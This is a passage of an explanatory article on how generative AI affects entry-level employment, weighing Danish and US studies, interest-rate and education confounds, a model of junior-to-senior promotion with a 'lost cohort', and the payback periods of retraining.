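For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark about their use of AI chatbots. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, a kind of data that American researchers lack. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two have since found that employment of young workers is declining in Denmark too, but that the firms adopting AI have mostly reorganised tasks among their existing staff. In the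 United States, a study of 285,000 firms found that junior employment fell sharply at the firms that adopted generative AI.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement arises because the analyses focus on different groups of workers. In the payroll data, people aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of all workers. About 57% of them were in the more exposed jobs in 2022, so an 11% fall in their employment in those jobs reduces the age group's total employment by about 6%, and everyone's by well under 1%. That would barely show up in an analysis of total employment like the Yale lab's. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and the Yale analysis agree that there has been no widespread loss of jobs.

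Employment in exposed jobs can also fall without raising unemployment. A graduate who wanted to be a junior analyst but works in a café is missing from the exposed jobs in the payroll data. The household survey counts her as employed, so she doesn't raise the unemployment rate that Fairlie and Wu measured. The findings of the two studies can therefore both be correct.

ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it includes only firms that survived the whole period. The gap for young workers is smaller in national surveys, which are more representative. But those surveys interview relatively few recent graduates, so they could miss a real effect of modest size.

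"Exposure" to AI can mean the tasks AI could do, the tasks people use it for, or how a share price moves. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that most studies rank whole occupations or industries and compare trends, although AI affects particular tasks and skills. Borri and colleagues found that the usual rankings of occupations did little to predict which firms would cut back on advertising. Two studies that seem to confirm each other may be counting different firms and people as exposed.

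Many economists suspect that higher interest rates reduced entry-level hiring. The Federal Reserve raised rates steeply from 2022, just before ChatGPT was released, and firms that borrow or invest heavily tend to freeze hiring in response. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) makes this case. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested it by allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, along with other possible causes. The table gives the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations compared with the least exposed fifth.

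| What the comparison allows for | Gap since November 2022 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All of these | −8.0 (may be zero) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which has kept growing long after rates peaked. Education accounts for about half of it. Graduates' jobs may be in trouble for reasons unrelated to AI, such as firms having hired too many people in 2021. Or controlling for education may remove part of the effect the economists are looking for, because the jobs that need a degree are largely the jobs AI can do. These figures don't show which explanation is right. The exposed and less exposed occupations were also following different trends before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.

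Timing is probably the largest remaining difference. The first Danish study ended in 2024, before agents were of much use. In OpenRouter's data, agents accounted for 8.5% of the text that AI models processed in September 2025 and 77% a year later. But Stanford's institute for economic policy research dates the decline in hiring of young workers exposed to AI to 2022, in both Britain and America. ChatGPT was released only on November 30 of that year, which suggests that something else started the decline. AI is a more plausible explanation for why it has continued.

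AI has most likely cut junior hiring in exposed work, but by much less than 19%.

### The missing first rung

If AI does beginners' work, fewer people may learn to become experts. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in November 2026 that about ten people with AI could do much of the analysis that occupied a staff of roughly 35 during his tenure. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asked where senior people would come from if the junior posts disappeared.

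Friebel and colleagues built a model of this problem. A firm has a fixed amount of work, which senior and junior staff both do, the seniors faster. Each year some juniors learn enough to become seniors, and some people at both levels leave. In the long run the juniors who qualify must replace the seniors who leave, so

juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave ÷ share of juniors who become seniors

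Suppose 10% of a firm's seniors leave each year and 8% of its juniors are promoted. The firm then needs 1.25 juniors for each senior to keep the number of seniors steady. If a senior does two units of work and a junior does one, a firm with 325 units of work has 100 seniors and 125 juniors. If AI then makes everyone 50% more productive, the seniors can do 300 of the 325 units by themselves.

| | Seniors | Juniors |
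|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 125 |
| Year 1 | 100 | 17 |
| Year 2 | 91 | 34 |
| Year 3 | 85 | 47 |
| Year 5 | 77 | 63 |
| Long run | 67 | 83 |

No senior loses a job, but almost nobody can start a career at this firm in the first year. The old ratio eventually returns, and people who apply in year 5 have a much better chance of being hired than those who applied in year 1. Friebel and colleagues call the earlier applicants a "lost cohort". With larger shocks, the firm swings between having too few juniors and too many. The example exaggerates the speed of the change because the model lets a firm drop its juniors at once, while real firms mostly wait for them to leave and don't replace them. It also keeps the amount of work fixed. If customers bought 50% more when the price fell, the firm would need as many people as before.

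The firm cuts back on hiring juniors even though it will need seniors later, because it can hope to hire them from other firms. When every firm does this, there are no seniors to hire. If seniors are worth more to the firm that trained them, the hiring freeze also hurts that firm, which might make some managers reconsider. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard" for this reason.

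AI could also help beginners learn faster, as it did for the new customer service agents in Autor's example. That helps beginners who get hired, but if the share of juniors who qualify each year doubles, the firm needs only 0.6 juniors for each senior, and this time the change is permanent. There is also some doubt about how much people learn from work they do with AI. In an experiment that Friebel and colleagues cite, students with unrestricted access to an AI tool did better while they had it and worse in the exam without it.

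### Years to retrain

AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that operators' work was bound up with nearly everything else the company did, and that automatic switching at first paid for itself only in larger markets. A young woman who became an operator in a small town could have worked for decades before the machines arrived. AI agents spread through OpenRouter's traffic in a single year, though using an agent is far from replacing a person with one. Firms now face the same slow reorganisation that AT&T did, but they don't have to install new wiring.

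Retraining takes long enough that speed matters. Suppose a year of study costs a year's pay and raises pay by 9% from then on. The student needs about 11 years (1 ÷ 0.09) to earn back the lost pay. The table gives the same calculation for the estimates above and for a four-month industry programme.

| Training | Rise in pay | Years to earn back the lost pay |
|---|---|---|
| Year of community college, men | 9% | 11 |
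| Year of community college, women | 13% | 8 |
| Year of technical courses, men | 14% | 7 |
| Year of technical courses, women | 29% | 3½ |
| Four-month industry programme | 14% to 39% | 1 to 2½ |

These figures leave out fees, and they overstate the cost for someone who would have spent half the year unemployed anyway. Still, if machines took over the new work after five years, only the women on technical courses and the people on short programmes would gain more than they lost. An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, but apprentices earn a wage while they learn, so it is less risky than its length suggests. Paying for a four-year degree oneself is now much riskier.

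### What moving up would need

For most people to move up, automation would have to reach each occupation slowly. If an occupation's workers are spread evenly over 40-year careers, one in forty retires each year, so the occupation can halve in 20 years without anybody losing a job, provided it hires no beginners. Bank tellers' jobs fell slightly faster than that, by more than two-fifths in 15 years. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* includes a model that illustrates automation that is too fast. In one of its three possible outcomes, employment falls by 23% in the long run, with half of the fall in the first five years. About 12.5% of workers would retire in those five years, so the economy could avoid layoffs only if hardly any young people got a first job during that time.

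Displaced people would need plentiful openings elsewhere when they lose their jobs. American unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Davis and von Wachter's estimates suggest that losing a job at that level of unemployment costs workers less than it does in a slump. But employers added only 29,000 jobs that month. If many exposed occupations shrank together, laid-off workers would compete for the same jobs, and their losses would be closer to those in a slump.

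The training would have to be short, closely tied to an employer and open to people whom the successful programmes now turn away. It would also have to lead to work that won't be automated before the training pays off, which nobody can currently promise for desk work. Hands-on work is safer in this respect but often pays less.

Finally, somebody would have to pay for beginners to learn. A firm that trains a junior whose tasks a machine does more cheaply is paying for skills that will benefit whichever rival hires her later. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, has paid hospitals for decades to train new doctors, including radiologists, but hardly anyone does the same for junior analysts or programmers.
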